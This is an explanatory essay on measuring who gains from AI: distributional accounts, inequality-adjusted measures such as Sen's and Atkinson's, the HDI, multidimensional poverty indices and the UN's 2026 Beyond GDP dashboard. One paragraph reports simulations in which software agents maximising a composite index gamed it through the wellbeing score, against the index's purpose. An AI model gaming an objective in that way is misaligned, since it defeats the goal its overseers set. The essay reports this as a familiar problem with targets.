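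Wealth is becoming more concentrated even within the top 1%. In *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, Osmonbekov (2026) calculates that the richest 0.1% of households more than doubled their wealth between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, from $13.4 trillion to nearly $28 trillion. The wealth of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%. The richest 0.1% hold more than half of their assets in stocks and mutual funds, and technology companies drove much of the rise in share prices.

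Most countries have nothing this detailed. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, encourages them to publish breakdowns of household income, consumption, saving and wealth alongside the usual totals, but this can't be enforced. The United States already publishes comparable income figures that follow guidance from an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Breakdowns of household income leave out the profits that companies keep, so a country could follow the rulebook's advice and miss much of what AI companies earn for their owners.

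### Where gains from AI could go missing

Distributional national accounts leave out capital gains, as the ordinary accounts do, and count profits only when companies earn them. If an investor's AI shares rise from $1 million to $3 million because buyers expect higher profits, the accounts record no extra income for the investor until the companies earn those profits.

This rule makes sense because, if the expected profits arrive, they will count as income in later years, and adding the price rise would count the same gain twice. If they never arrive, the price will probably fall. But the investor is better off in the meantime, because they can sell the shares or borrow against them today. This gain shows up in wealth accounts. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about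 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. An AI boom could therefore raise the top 1%'s share of wealth for years before it affects their share of income.

In its wealth accounts, the Federal Reserve assumes that every group holds the same mix of stocks, Osmonbekov reports, citing Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago. If the richest 0.1% own mostly AI companies and everyone else owns index funds, the accounts will understate the richest group's gains whenever AI shares beat the market. Zwick also attributes the divide within the top 1% to the unusual shocks of recent years and doubts that it will last.

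Dividends are one of the main clues to who owns what in income accounts, so profits are hard to assign when a company pays none. Auten and Splinter divide three-quarters of the kept profits on directly held shares according to the dividends that people report. Piketty and colleagues give dividends half the weight and then correct the very top with published lists of billionaires. They note that Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg together had a claim to about $16 billion of corporate profits in 2019. Auten and Splinter's method assigns them almost none of it, because their companies paid no dividends and they sold few shares. The method would also miss founders' income from an AI company that reinvests all its profits.

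Private companies are even harder to value because their shares have no daily market price. The best evidence is often the price that a few investors negotiated for a small stake in the latest funding round, which may have been many months ago. An AI company can report losses for years while investors value it at billions of dollars. Its owners' gains would then barely appear in income accounts and would be uncertain in wealth accounts.

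Cross-border ownership can cause income to be counted in the wrong country. Under the international rules, a foreign shareholder's share of a company's retained profits generally counts as that shareholder's income only if the stake is at least 10%. Suppose a Norwegian pension fund owns 1% of an American AI company that retains all its profits. The US accounts include the fund's share of those profits in US national income and divide it among American households. Norway's accounts leave it out, although Norwegian pensioners own the claim to it.

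The error can also run the other way. If the AI company moved its legal headquarters to Ireland and had only small shareholders, the profits it kept would count as Irish national income, even if most of its shareholders were American. Ireland's statistics office publishes a modified total that excludes such profits, because the standard total is a poor measure of Irish living standards.

Researchers cannot always identify a business's owners. Piketty and colleagues cite a study of US partnerships in 2011 in which researchers could not identify the partners who received 11% of business income. Later work traced most of these partners to companies in tax havens, which might belong to foreigners, American pension funds or rich Americans. Piketty and colleagues think the most important improvement to the data would be a register linking every US business to its ultimate owners. Researchers in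 France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway already use records of this kind. With such a register, statisticians could look up who owns an AI company and divide its profits among those owners, whether or not it paid a dividend.

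## How can one number reflect both the size and the division of income?

People can look at the same table of income growth by group and disagree about whether growth favoured the middle or the top. Economists can combine the size and the division of income in one number, but they first have to decide how much an extra dollar is worth to people at different incomes.

A small example shows how the main methods differ. Five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, in thousands of dollars. After AI spreads through their economy, their incomes are 10, 20, 30, 44 and 196. Mean income rises by 50%, from 40 to 60, but the median stays at 30. Three people gain nothing, and one receives 96 of the extra 100.

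### Sen's measure

Subramanian (2025), in *Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality*, counts the Gini index among the most widely used measures of income inequality. It compares every person's income with everyone else's:

*G* = average difference between two people's incomes / (2 × mean income)

The average covers every possible pair, including each person paired with themselves. In the example, the average difference is 32 before AI, so the Gini is 32/80 = 0.40. After AI, the Gini is 0.528.

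The Gini contains no information about how large incomes are. If everyone's income doubled, it would stay the same. Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, therefore combined it with the mean:

*S* = mean income × (1 − *G*)

Sen's measure rises from 40 × 0.6 = 24 to 60 × 0.472 = 28.3, a gain of 18%.

The textbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives a formula that is easier to picture, in which *S* is the average of the lower income in every pair. Each pair comes from drawing a name from a hat, putting it back, and drawing again. With five people, there are 25 possible pairs of draws. The poorest person's income counts in nine of them, and the richest person's counts in only one, when their name is drawn twice. An extra dollar for the poorest person therefore adds nine times as much to *S* as an extra dollar for the richest.

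These weights depend only on people's ranks. The richest person's dollar has the same weight whether that person earns 100 or 100 million.

In a whole country, the weights fall evenly from about twice the average for the poorest person to almost zero for the richest. Sen's measure then rises much less with gains at the very top than the example suggests, because the richest person in the example represents a fifth of the population. Suppose the top 1% receive 20% of all income, the Gini is 0.42, and AI raises mean income by 50%, with the whole gain going to that 1%. Sen's measure then rises by less than 1%.

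### Atkinson's measure

In 1970, the British economist Anthony Atkinson asked what income, if everyone had it, would be as good for society as the actual unequal incomes. Economists call this the equally distributed equivalent income. According to Aaberge (2017), the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier, and Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own paper.

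The answer depends on a number called inequality aversion, written ε, which sets how much extra weight gains to worse-off people receive. For *n* people with incomes *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the formula is

*E* = ((*y*₁^(1−ε) + *y*₂^(1−ε) + … + *y*ₙ^(1−ε)) / *n*)^(1/(1−ε))

When aversion is 0, *E* is the mean. As aversion rises, *E* gets closer to the lowest income. The formula is undefined when aversion is exactly 1, so *E* is defined there as the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* incomes).

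At an aversion of 2, *E* is the number of people divided by the sum of one over each income:

5 / (1/10 + 1/20 + 1/30 + 1/40 + 1/100) = 22.9

The poorest person contributes 0.1 of the 0.218 in this fraction's denominator, and the richest contributes only 0.01. When the top income nearly doubles, the richest person's contribution falls to 0.005, so *E* barely changes.

The last column of this table gives the value of an extra dollar to the poorest person, compared with an extra dollar to the richest, before AI changes their incomes.

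| Measure | Before | After | Change | Poorest person's dollar, relative to richest's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 60 | +50% | 1 |
| Atkinson, aversion 0.5 | 34.7 | 45.5 | +31% | 3.2 |
| Sen | 24 | 28.3 | +18% | 9 |
| Atkinson, aversion 1 | 29.9 | 34.9 | +17% | 10 |
| Atkinson, aversion 2 | 22.9 | 23.7 | +3% | 100 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 0% | Neither counts |

The gap between *E* and the mean also measures inequality. Someone with an aversion of 1 would give up 25% of total income before AI, and 42% afterwards, to have the rest divided equally.

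None of these measures falls when a rich person gains and nobody else loses. People who think a wider gap does harm in itself, for example by giving the rich more political power, would need a different measure.

### How averse should a measure be?

Numbers like 0.5 and 2 mean little on their own. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, link them to a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun. In 1975 Okun imagined one family with an income of $45,000 and four with $5,000 each. A government taxes the rich family $4,000 and carries the money to the others in a leaky bucket. The leak represents administrative costs and people's weaker incentive to work. Okun asked how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile.

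Okun's answer was 60%, which would leave $400 for each poor family and implies an inequality aversion of about 0.43. By that standard, the AI boom in the five-person example would be worth about 34%, which is less than the rise in the mean but much more than the figure from Sen's measure.

For a small transfer, the largest acceptable leak is

*b* = 1 − (poor person's income / rich person's income)^ε

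If the rich person has ten times the poor person's income, someone with an aversion of 0.5 would accept a leak of 68%. At an aversion of 1, they would accept 90%. At 2, they would accept 99%, which means taking $100 from the rich person to give the poor person $1. Many people who like the idea of a strongly egalitarian measure would probably reject that trade.

*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes aversion as a property of whoever compares the incomes. Two people can judge the same country with different aversions, and surveys of the public produce widely varying values. Gaspar and colleagues therefore apply the same aversion to every country in each comparison. These are some of their results for 2015, in 2011 dollars per person, adjusted for price differences between countries.

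| Country | Mean income | Aversion 0.5 | Aversion 1.5 | Aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24,128 | 20,880 | 14,404 | 7,985 |
| Sweden | 18,495 | 17,470 | 15,478 | 14,102 |
| United Kingdom | 18,176 | 16,373 | 13,141 | 10,623 |

The United States is well ahead at an inequality aversion of 0.5, but behind Sweden at 1.5 and behind both countries at 2. In the full comparison of 139 countries, 13% ranked at least two places lower by Atkinson's measure than by mean income when inequality aversion was set to 0.2, and 51% did when it was set to 2.

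Between 2003 and 2015, most of the change in Atkinson's measure came from changes in mean incomes, even at an inequality aversion of 2. This is reasonable evidence that GDP per head has been a tolerable guide to progress. It would no longer be if AI changed the division of income much faster than it changed in those years.

The US figure nearly halves between aversions of 1.5 and 2, probably because of a few very low incomes in the survey data. High aversion makes the measure very sensitive to such incomes. If the poorest of the five people had an income of 1 instead of 10, the mean before AI would be 4.5% lower, but Atkinson's measure at an aversion of 2 would be 80% lower. A single zero income makes the measure zero at any aversion of 1 or more. Surveys do contain such incomes, sometimes because a business had a bad year or people understated their earnings, so statisticians have to decide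 how to handle them.

### The World Bank's version

Few people outside economics use either measure. In *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025) searched EconLit, a database of economics research, and found 61,493 documents that mentioned average income, but only 744 that mentioned the Atkinson index and 258 the Sen index. They think the formulas put people off.

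They also prove that no measure can combine three properties people might want. The first is that the measure is in units of income, such as dollars a day. The second is that a country's figure is the population-weighted average of the figures for its regions or occupations. The third is that the measure improves whenever money moves from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing their positions. Sen's and Atkinson's measures lack the second property.

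The World Bank's global prosperity gap is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach $25 a day, so it is a ratio rather than an amount of money. Someone on $12.50 a day contributes a factor of 2 and someone on $50 a factor of 0.5, and a lower average is better. Using an average would help in studying AI because statisticians could split a change in the national figure into the parts that came from, say, office workers and everyone else.

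The prosperity gap equals $25 divided by Atkinson's measure at an aversion of 2, so the two always rank societies in the same order. The World Bank has therefore adopted a high aversion to inequality without having to mention the parameter. At this level, a dollar for someone on $2.50 a day counts a hundred times as much as a dollar for someone on $25.

Adjusting for distribution can make growth look better as well as worse. Between 1990 and 2019, incomes grew rapidly in East and South Asia, and Kraay and colleagues find that their measure improved much faster than the world's average income.

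### The option in the 2026 UN report

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) recommends that countries publish a few headline indicators next to GDP, in addition to a dashboard of separate ones. Its members could not agree on a headline indicator, but they describe two possibilities. The simpler one starts from household disposable income per person and adjusts it for inequality. (The other adds health and further parts of life.)

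The adjustment compares each country's inequality with a fixed reference level, the global median in some base year. Countries with less inequality than this get an upward adjustment, and countries with more get a downward one. If the measure of inequality is the Gini, one formula that fits this description is

adjusted income = disposable income per person × (1 − *G*) / (1 − reference *G*)

If the reference Gini is 0.35, the five-person society has an adjusted income of 40 × 0.60/0.65 = 36.9 before AI and 43.6 afterwards. A society with the same mean of 40 but a Gini of 0.30 has an adjusted income of 43.1.

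The growth rate is 18%, the same as with Sen's measure, because the reference level cancels out. The main purpose of the reference level is to keep the figures close to ordinary incomes. Without it, the figure for a country with typical inequality would be 35% lower.

Fixing the reference level over time matters more, because it keeps a worldwide rise in inequality visible in the adjusted figures. If AI increased inequality in every country at once, a reference level that moved with the global median would also rise, hiding much of the deterioration.

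The expert group leaves open which measure of inequality to use. It mentions the Gini, Atkinson's index, the income share of the richest 1%, and ratios between the shares of different groups. These could give very different results. For example, multiplying income by one minus the top 1%'s share would give the same figure even if money moved from poor households to well-off households outside the top 1%. The group acknowledges that combining income with inequality requires a judgement about how averse to inequality a society is.

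Starting from disposable income avoids some of GDP's problems but, like other figures for household income, it leaves out the profits that companies keep. This may not matter much for measuring how most people are doing, but it matters more for tracing where all the income went.

### An index built to monitor AI's effects

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, argues that AI regulation checks individual systems and has no limit on the damage that automation as a whole can do to an economy. To show the damage, Kandasamy uses a Gini-adjusted index of GDP per head for the G7 countries from 2010 to 2026. The calculation for each year is

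(1 − *G*) × real GDP per head / consumer price index

divided by the same quantity for 2010. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that people are better off than in 2010, after allowing for inequality and inflation.

Real GDP per head, also set to 1 in 2010, is above this index in all seven countries throughout the period. The gap widens sharply after 2022, as investment in AI accelerates, and is largest in the United States. Kandasamy interprets the gap as a sign that productivity gains are growing faster than they reach households.

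Real GDP already excludes price changes, so the formula removes inflation twice. Kandasamy calls this deliberate and defends it by arguing that the two price indices cover different goods. The GDP deflator, which statisticians use to calculate real GDP, covers everything a country produces, including machinery and exports, while the consumer price index covers what households buy, including imports.

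The difference between the two indices is worth measuring, because a rise in the price of imported food reduces what households can buy even if output is unchanged. But the formula divides by the entire rise in consumer prices, including the part that the GDP deflator has already removed, so it doesn't isolate that difference.

Suppose all prices and money incomes rise by 30% and nothing else changes. Everyone can buy what they could before. Real GDP per head and the Gini stay the same, and the two price indices rise equally, but Kandasamy's index falls from 1 to 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Even steady inflation of 2% a year would lower it by 18% in a decade with no change in anyone's living standards.

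Dividing GDP in current prices only once, by consumer prices, fixes the problem. In the example, 1.3/1.3 = 1, so the index does not change. If consumer prices had risen by 35% and output prices by 30%, the repaired index would fall to 1.30/1.35 = 0.96, reflecting the squeeze on households that Kandasamy wants to capture. The original formula would give 0.74.

Public data are enough to work out how much of the reported gap for the United States comes from counting inflation twice. The World Bank's *GINI Index for the United States*, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 40.2 in 2010. It was 41.7 in 2022 and 41.8 in both 2023 and 2024, according to a later World Bank update. Consumer prices rose by 44% between 2010 and 2024, and by 7.2% between 2022 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table shows the percentage by which the Gini-adjusted index is below real GDP per head.

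| Gap in the United States | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| With division by consumer prices | 27% | 32% |
| Without it | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Almost all of the gap, and almost all of its growth after 2022, comes from inflation. Real GDP per head rose by 3.9% between 2022 and 2024, according to the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*. Kandasamy's formula corrects this figure for prices a second time, which turns the rise into a fall of about 3%. Without that second correction, the index would have risen by 3.8%. The same flaw affects the other six countries, since any country with rising consumer prices will show a gap unless its inequality falls a great deal.

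AI is unlikely to explain the two-point jump in the US Gini between 2021 and 2022, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022 and the government was withdrawing its pandemic support that year.

AI may still have affected the division of income. The World Bank's Gini relies on household surveys, which often miss very high incomes, and as of April 2026 its latest US figure was for 2024. An index that uses it could show gains at the top late or not at all.

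### Can one number be trusted?

These measures depend only on the list of incomes, not on who has which income. In the five-person example, the person who earned 100 might be the one who now earns 196. Or that person might have lost a well-paid job to AI and now earn 20, while the person who used to earn 20 started a successful AI company. Every measure in this section gives the same result in both cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers need records that follow the same people over time.

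When a single number becomes a target, it can be raised in ways that defeat its purpose. Kandasamy ran simulations in which software agents learned to maximise a broader index, which multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability. The agents raised the index mainly through the wellbeing score, combining a lot of automation with little redistribution, contrary to the index's purpose. Kandasamy concludes that governments would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately. The simulation is too stylised to be strong evidence about real governments, but this is a familiar problem with official targets.

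The most common objection is that inequality aversion is a value judgement, which statisticians shouldn't make for everyone else. I think this is correct, but it applies equally to using the mean, which amounts to setting aversion at zero.

A statistical agency can avoid choosing a single level of aversion to inequality by publishing results for several. The choice will often make little difference. Using the official growth rates for the five US income groups in 2025, Atkinson's measure rises by 5.0% at an aversion of 1 and 4.8% at an aversion of 2. Sen's measure rises by 5.0%, and the mean rose by 4.9%. These calculations treat everyone within a fifth as having the same income, so they could miss a surge among the top 1%, but they suggest that the dispute over whether the middle or the top did better that year concerned a very small difference.

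In other cases the choice of aversion decides the result. Suppose a different AI boom had given each of the five people an extra 5, instead of giving 96 to the richest and 4 to the next richest. The total gain would be only a quarter as large. Atkinson's measure ranks the larger, unequal boom higher at any aversion up to about 0.8, and the smaller, equal one higher from about 0.9. An agency could publish this crossover point and leave readers to judge how much loss they would accept in a transfer from rich to poor.

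## How can health, work and other parts of life be counted alongside income?

Sen's and Atkinson's measures use only incomes, so neither would change if AI helped people live longer, or if it left them lonely and out of work with benefits that replaced their lost pay. Health, work and friendship are measured in different units from income, so statisticians must either convert them to a common scale or publish them separately.

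### The Human Development Index

The best-known index of this kind is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out how it combines health, education and income. Each gets a score from 0 to 1:

- Health is life expectancy at birth, with a score of 0 at 20 years and 1 at 85.
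- Education is the average of two scores. One is for the years of schooling that a child starting school can expect, out of 18, and the other is for the years that adults over 25 have completed, out of 15.
- Income is national income per head, adjusted for price differences between countries, on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000. On this scale every doubling of income adds the same amount to the score.

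The index is the geometric mean of the three scores.

India had a Human Development Index (HDI) of 0.700 in 2025, according to Business Standard's *India breaks into high human development league for the first time* (2026). Life expectancy was 72.5 years, children could expect 13 years of schooling, and adults had completed 7.3. These figures give scores of about 0.81 for health and 0.60 for education, so the score for income must be about 0.70.

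Giving the three scores equal weight still implies a rate of exchange between them. At India's level, one more year of life expectancy raises the index by the same amount as a 9% rise in income. That rate follows from where UNDP set the ends of each scale, not from evidence about what Indians would choose. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls equal weighting transparent and easy to communicate, but "essentially arbitrary".

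The ordinary HDI uses national averages, so UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted version. It applies Atkinson's measure to each dimension separately, at an inequality aversion of 1, and reduces the score by the percentage that inequality costs. These are the results for India:

| | Health | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Reduction for inequality | 15.1% | 36.9% | 36.1% |
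| Adjusted score | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The geometric mean of the adjusted scores is 0.490, so India loses 30% of its HDI to inequality, mostly because of unequal schooling and income. The average loss worldwide is 21.5%. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex I HDI Table* (2025), which uses 2023 data, shows losses of 17.0% in Türkiye, 6.3% in Norway and 5.0% in Iceland.

### How the index would respond to an AI boom

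The adjusted index can fall even when some people gain and nobody loses. In the five-person society from the previous section, AI raised mean income from $40,000 to $60,000, and almost all the gain went to the richest person. The HDI's income score would rise from 0.905 to 0.966. But the reduction for inequality would grow from 25% to 42%, so the adjusted score would drop from 0.68 to 0.56. If health and education stayed the same, the whole index would fall by 6%, although Atkinson's measure of income would rise by 17%.

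The fall occurs because the index takes a logarithmic score, which rises slowly with income, and applies a reduction based on ordinary incomes. People who think a wider gap is harmful in itself might welcome the result, but few readers of the index would guess it has this property.

Income above $75,000 per person adds nothing to the score, and several rich countries have already passed that level. An AI boom in those countries could change the income part of the adjusted index only by changing inequality.

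Neither version of the HDI includes work. If AI took over half the jobs in a middle-income country while output rose, the ordinary HDI would probably go up. People's schooling would be unchanged, and any damage to their health might take years to affect life expectancy.

The HDI also moves slowly, partly because most adults finished school long ago. It rose by 0.001 worldwide in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). Outside the pandemic years, this was the slowest progress since the index began, even though the world economy grew that year. Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) reports UNDP's explanation, which does not involve AI, that conflict, food shortages and an unstable climate are holding back developing regions.

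### When the same people lack everything

Two societies might each have three people. In the first, one person is ill, another has no schooling and the third is poor. In the second, one person is ill, unschooled and poor, and the other two lack nothing. The HDI and its adjusted version would be the same for both societies, because they treat each dimension separately and a third of people are deprived in each one. Most people would still say the second society is worse in some way.

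Automation by AI could easily cause several losses for the same person. Someone who loses a job may also lose health insurance, daily company and a reason to keep learning. If those losses fall on one group, national averages for income, health and loneliness could all look tolerable even though that group is doing badly on all three.

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a method that starts from the person instead. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, describe how it works:

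1. Choose some indicators and set a minimum standard for each, such as a certain number of years of schooling.
2. Record which standards each person fails to meet, then add up the weights of those indicators to get a deprivation score for that person.
3. Count a person as poor if the score reaches a chosen cutoff.
4. Multiply the share of people who are poor by the average deprivation score among the poor.

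Suppose ten people are assessed on four equally weighted indicators, and anyone who falls short on at least half of them counts as poor. In the first year, four people fall short on two indicators each. In the second year, one of them is no longer poor, but the other three are worse off.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Things that each poor person lacks | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Share of people who are poor | 0.40 | 0.30 |
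| Average deprivation score of the poor | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Index | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Fewer people are poor in the second year but the index is worse, so a government that published only the poverty rate could report an improvement.

The index averages over everyone, counting people who are not poor as zero, so statisticians can split it by group. If five of the ten people are office workers, including the person who lacks four things and one of those who lack three, the index is 0.35 for office workers and 0.15 for everyone else. Statisticians can also split the index by indicator to see what poor people lack most often.

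UNDP and the Oxford research centre that Alkire directs use this method for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index. The index has ten indicators of health, education and living standards, and covers more than 100 countries. Xinhua reports that the number of people who are poor by this measure has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010. More than 50 national statistics offices have adopted their own versions.

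The global index is little use for tracking AI's effects in rich countries, because its standards cover basic needs such as electricity, clean water and nutrition. Alkire and colleagues propose a second index with more demanding standards, including digital access. They would also like a wellbeing index modelled on Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index, which uses 33 indicators in nine domains, including community, culture and time use. Bhutan counts people as unhappy if they meet the standards on less than half of the weighted indicators, and as deeply happy if they meet them on 77% or more. In 2022, people in some of its poorer regions did better than people in prosperous towns, because they tended to have stronger communities and better psychological wellbeing.

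Bhutan's index doesn't require people to meet every standard to count as happy. That would be useful if AI greatly reduced paid work. Someone who gladly gave up a job and has good health, friends and enough money could still count as doing well, while someone who lost their health, friends and savings after a layoff would not.

Alkire and colleagues compare counting methods with dashboards and with composite indices such as the HDI, and find that only counting methods meet all eight of their criteria. But they chose the criteria themselves, and two of them nearly describe the counting method. One is that a measure should cover the same person's condition in several dimensions, and the other is that it should focus on minimum standards.

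The cutoff also creates a weakness that those criteria don't cover. Suppose a government can provide two missing things. If it gives one each to two people who lack two, both stop counting as poor, and in a society of ten the index falls by 0.10. If it gives both to one person who lacks all four, the index falls by 0.05. A government that wanted to lower the index as much as possible on a given budget would therefore help people just below the poverty line first and the worst-off last.

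The method measures only shortfalls from minimum standards, so gains at the top don't affect it. It could show whether an AI boom had left people below those standards, but it would have to be paired with a measure of how much the winners had gained.

### The UN's 31 indicators

Indicators published side by side don't have to be converted to a common scale. In May 2026, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a four-part dashboard of 31 indicators, nearly half of them taken from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

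**Foundational principles** has five indicators, which cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet. They include deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions.

**Current well-being** is the largest part, with 14 indicators. These include household disposable income, healthy life expectancy, children's reading and mathematics, safety after dark, life satisfaction, and time spent on unpaid housework and care.

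**Equity and inclusion** has six:

- the share of wealth held by the richest 1%
- the Gini index
- the share of people below a poverty line that is fixed at a starting level
- women's average hourly pay as a proportion of men's
- the share of rural people who live within 2 km of an all-season road
- the multidimensional poverty index

**Sustainability and resilience** has another six, which track what a society passes on to the future, including buildings, machines, natural resources and trust between people.

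The expert group uses AI to illustrate why GDP is not enough. AI could greatly speed up productivity growth and, at the same time, bring mass unemployment and new weapons. The group therefore considers it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone. It notes that the Industrial Revolution eventually raised average incomes, but only after many people's living standards had stagnated for decades. It thinks AI will probably affect every area of its framework, and wants experts to revise the indicators as technology changes.

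Even so, none of the 31 indicators concerns AI directly. The group left out technology and other causes of progress on purpose, to keep the dashboard to outcomes. The labour share is missing too, so the dashboard would not show income moving from workers to owners unless the shift affected household incomes or wealth. Several indicators could still react to AI:

| Indicator | What AI might do to it | Available data |
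|---|---|---|
| Labour underutilisation | Raise it, if displaced workers cannot find enough work | Yearly in 66% of countries |
| Young people not in work, education or training | Raise it, if firms hire fewer beginners | About half of countries |
| Loneliness | Raise or lower it | Yearly in more than 140 countries, from the polling company Gallup |
| Digital skills | Raise them, or make the current definition obsolete | About half of countries |
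| Wealth share of the richest 1% | Raise it, if AI companies' shares keep gaining value | Based directly on surveys and wealth accounts in about 30% of countries |

Labour underutilisation is a better measure for this purpose than the unemployment rate because it also includes people who want more hours and people who want a job but have stopped looking. A translator whose work has shrunk to one day a week, and who wants more, counts as employed in the unemployment statistics but also as underutilised.

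The indicator for young people can understate a shortage of entry-level jobs. If graduates respond to the shortage by staying at university, they count as being in education, so the indicator does not rise.

AI's effect on loneliness is harder to predict. Gallup asks people whether they felt lonely for much of the previous day. AI companions might reduce the number who say yes, while also reducing the time people spend with each other. The expert group accepts that social cohesion involves more than loneliness.

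It also concedes that its indicator of digital skills does not fully capture who gets the opportunities and who bears the risks. An office worker who can now get an AI system to build a spreadsheet may never learn to build one. A survey might record that as a missing skill, even though the worker can do more than before.

### How the OECD's framework differs

The expert group drew on earlier work by the OECD, which launched its Better Life Initiative in 2011. The OECD's wellbeing framework covers eleven dimensions of present life and four kinds of resources for the future: natural, human, economic and social. It uses more than 80 indicators, many more than the UN's dashboard.

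Some differences between the UN and OECD frameworks matter for AI. The OECD covers job quality as well as employment, and treats housing and work-life balance as separate dimensions. If AI left most people employed but software set their pace and monitored every minute, the UN's work indicators might not change, but the harm could be recorded under job quality in the OECD's framework.

The UN and the OECD also treat inequality differently. The UN puts most of its inequality indicators in one part of the dashboard. The OECD measures inequality within each dimension by comparing groups such as men and women, comparing the top with the bottom, and counting people below a minimum. This makes it easier to notice, for example, that average health is improving while the health of people with little education is not. But gaps within each dimension do not show whether the same people are at the bottom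 of all of them. The UN's dashboard includes the multidimensional poverty index for that purpose.

The OECD designed its framework mainly for its own members. The UN's framework has to work in countries with small statistical offices, which is why it is modest in size and includes indicators such as the distance to a road.

### Old data and unfinished negotiations

Several of the UN's indicators lag by two to four years on average. In early 2026, the latest figures for healthy life expectancy were from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The latest for low-birthweight babies were from 2020, and the latest for air pollution in cities were from 2019. The Gini index is available for 87% of countries, but on average they produce it only once every three years.

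If AI displaced many workers in 2027, a dashboard with these delays might not show the effects on health until about 2030. The expert group wants every indicator published at least once a year, and notes that GDP is influential partly because it comes out quarterly. Many statistical offices don't have the money to publish faster.

The group did not agree on either of its two options for a headline indicator. The broader option would start with inequality-adjusted disposable income and reduce it when a country fell below a benchmark, such as the median country's level, in health, environmental quality or other areas. The size of each reduction would depend on people's preferences, which researchers have estimated for health but not yet for some other parts of life.

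Governments are divided over the same question. The UN's member states began informal talks in May 2026, when the group presented its proposals. In September, Spain, which was helping to lead the talks, circulated a paper that drew on more than 160 submissions. Some contributors want no headline number, others want a few, and others want a single composite index (United Nations, 2026).

The talks resumed on 10 November, led by Spain and Malaysia. Governments had not yet adopted the dashboard, because the roadmap for the talks begins with thematic discussions and only then leads to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Governments can use the dashboard without a resolution, and Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics.

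### Does a dashboard avoid the choice of weights?

The main argument for a dashboard is that people can agree on what belongs in it without agreeing on how much each part matters. A dashboard also helps identify particular problems. A health ministry can act on low birthweight, but it can't tell from a fall in an overall index where to start. Each indicator can also come from the best available source, even if the sources cover different people and years.

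The parts of life worth measuring also change at different speeds. George Gray Molina of UNDP said at a UN event in July 2026 that happiness and people's sense of safety can shift from day to day, while natural resources change over decades. If fast and slow measures are combined in one number, short-term swings might hide a slow decline.

But a dashboard often can't show whether life has improved overall. Suppose that after five years of rapid AI adoption, disposable income is up 15% and healthy life expectancy is up by half a year, but labour underutilisation has risen by four percentage points and more people are lonely. Supporters of the technology would quote the first two figures and critics would quote the others. With 31 indicators, a government can almost always find a few that improved. People the expert group consulted also worried that too much complexity would lead everyone to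 rely on GDP again.

Marc Fleurbaey, an economist at the Paris School of Economics who advised the expert group on dashboards and headline indicators, argues in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026) that people who use a dashboard still weight its indicators but leave the weights unstated. In his view, anyone who makes consistent decisions from a dashboard is already ranking combinations of its indicators, and a single number can represent that ranking.

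Weighing outcomes inconsistently can lead to worse results for the same money. For example, a minister can afford one programme a year, and all the programmes cost the same. In the first year, the minister chooses a programme that cuts loneliness by one point over one that cuts labour underutilisation by two points. In the second year, each programme would cut one of the two by one point, and the minister chooses to cut underutilisation. After two years, loneliness and underutilisation have each fallen by one point. The opposite choice in both years would also have cut loneliness by one point, but would have cut underutilisation by two.

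Fleurbaey's argument is convincing for a single decision-maker, but it applies less well to a parliament. Majorities change from one vote to the next, and even a group whose members each have consistent preferences can vote for A over B, B over C and C over A. A country's decisions may not reflect any single set of weights, and a dashboard gives people who disagree a common set of facts to argue about.

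Fleurbaey wants statisticians to publish several indexes rather than one for everyone. Each would represent a reasonable school of thought about a good society, and he lists egalitarians, libertarians, meritocrats and utilitarians. Each index would have a dashboard showing what made it rise or fall. The choice of index would come first and determine what goes into the dashboard. He thinks that starting with a list of domains produces agreement only because the list includes everyone's favourites.

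These indices could give opposite answers about who benefits from AI. A simple libertarian measure divides a person's disposable income by their market income, which it treats as fully deserved. An AI founder who earns $10 million and keeps $6 million after tax scores 0.6. A former call-centre worker who earns $10,000 from odd jobs and has $25,000 after benefits scores 2.5, so the founder is worse off by this measure. An egalitarian measure based on living conditions would reverse the order, and a utilitarian could ask both people how satisfied they are with their lives.

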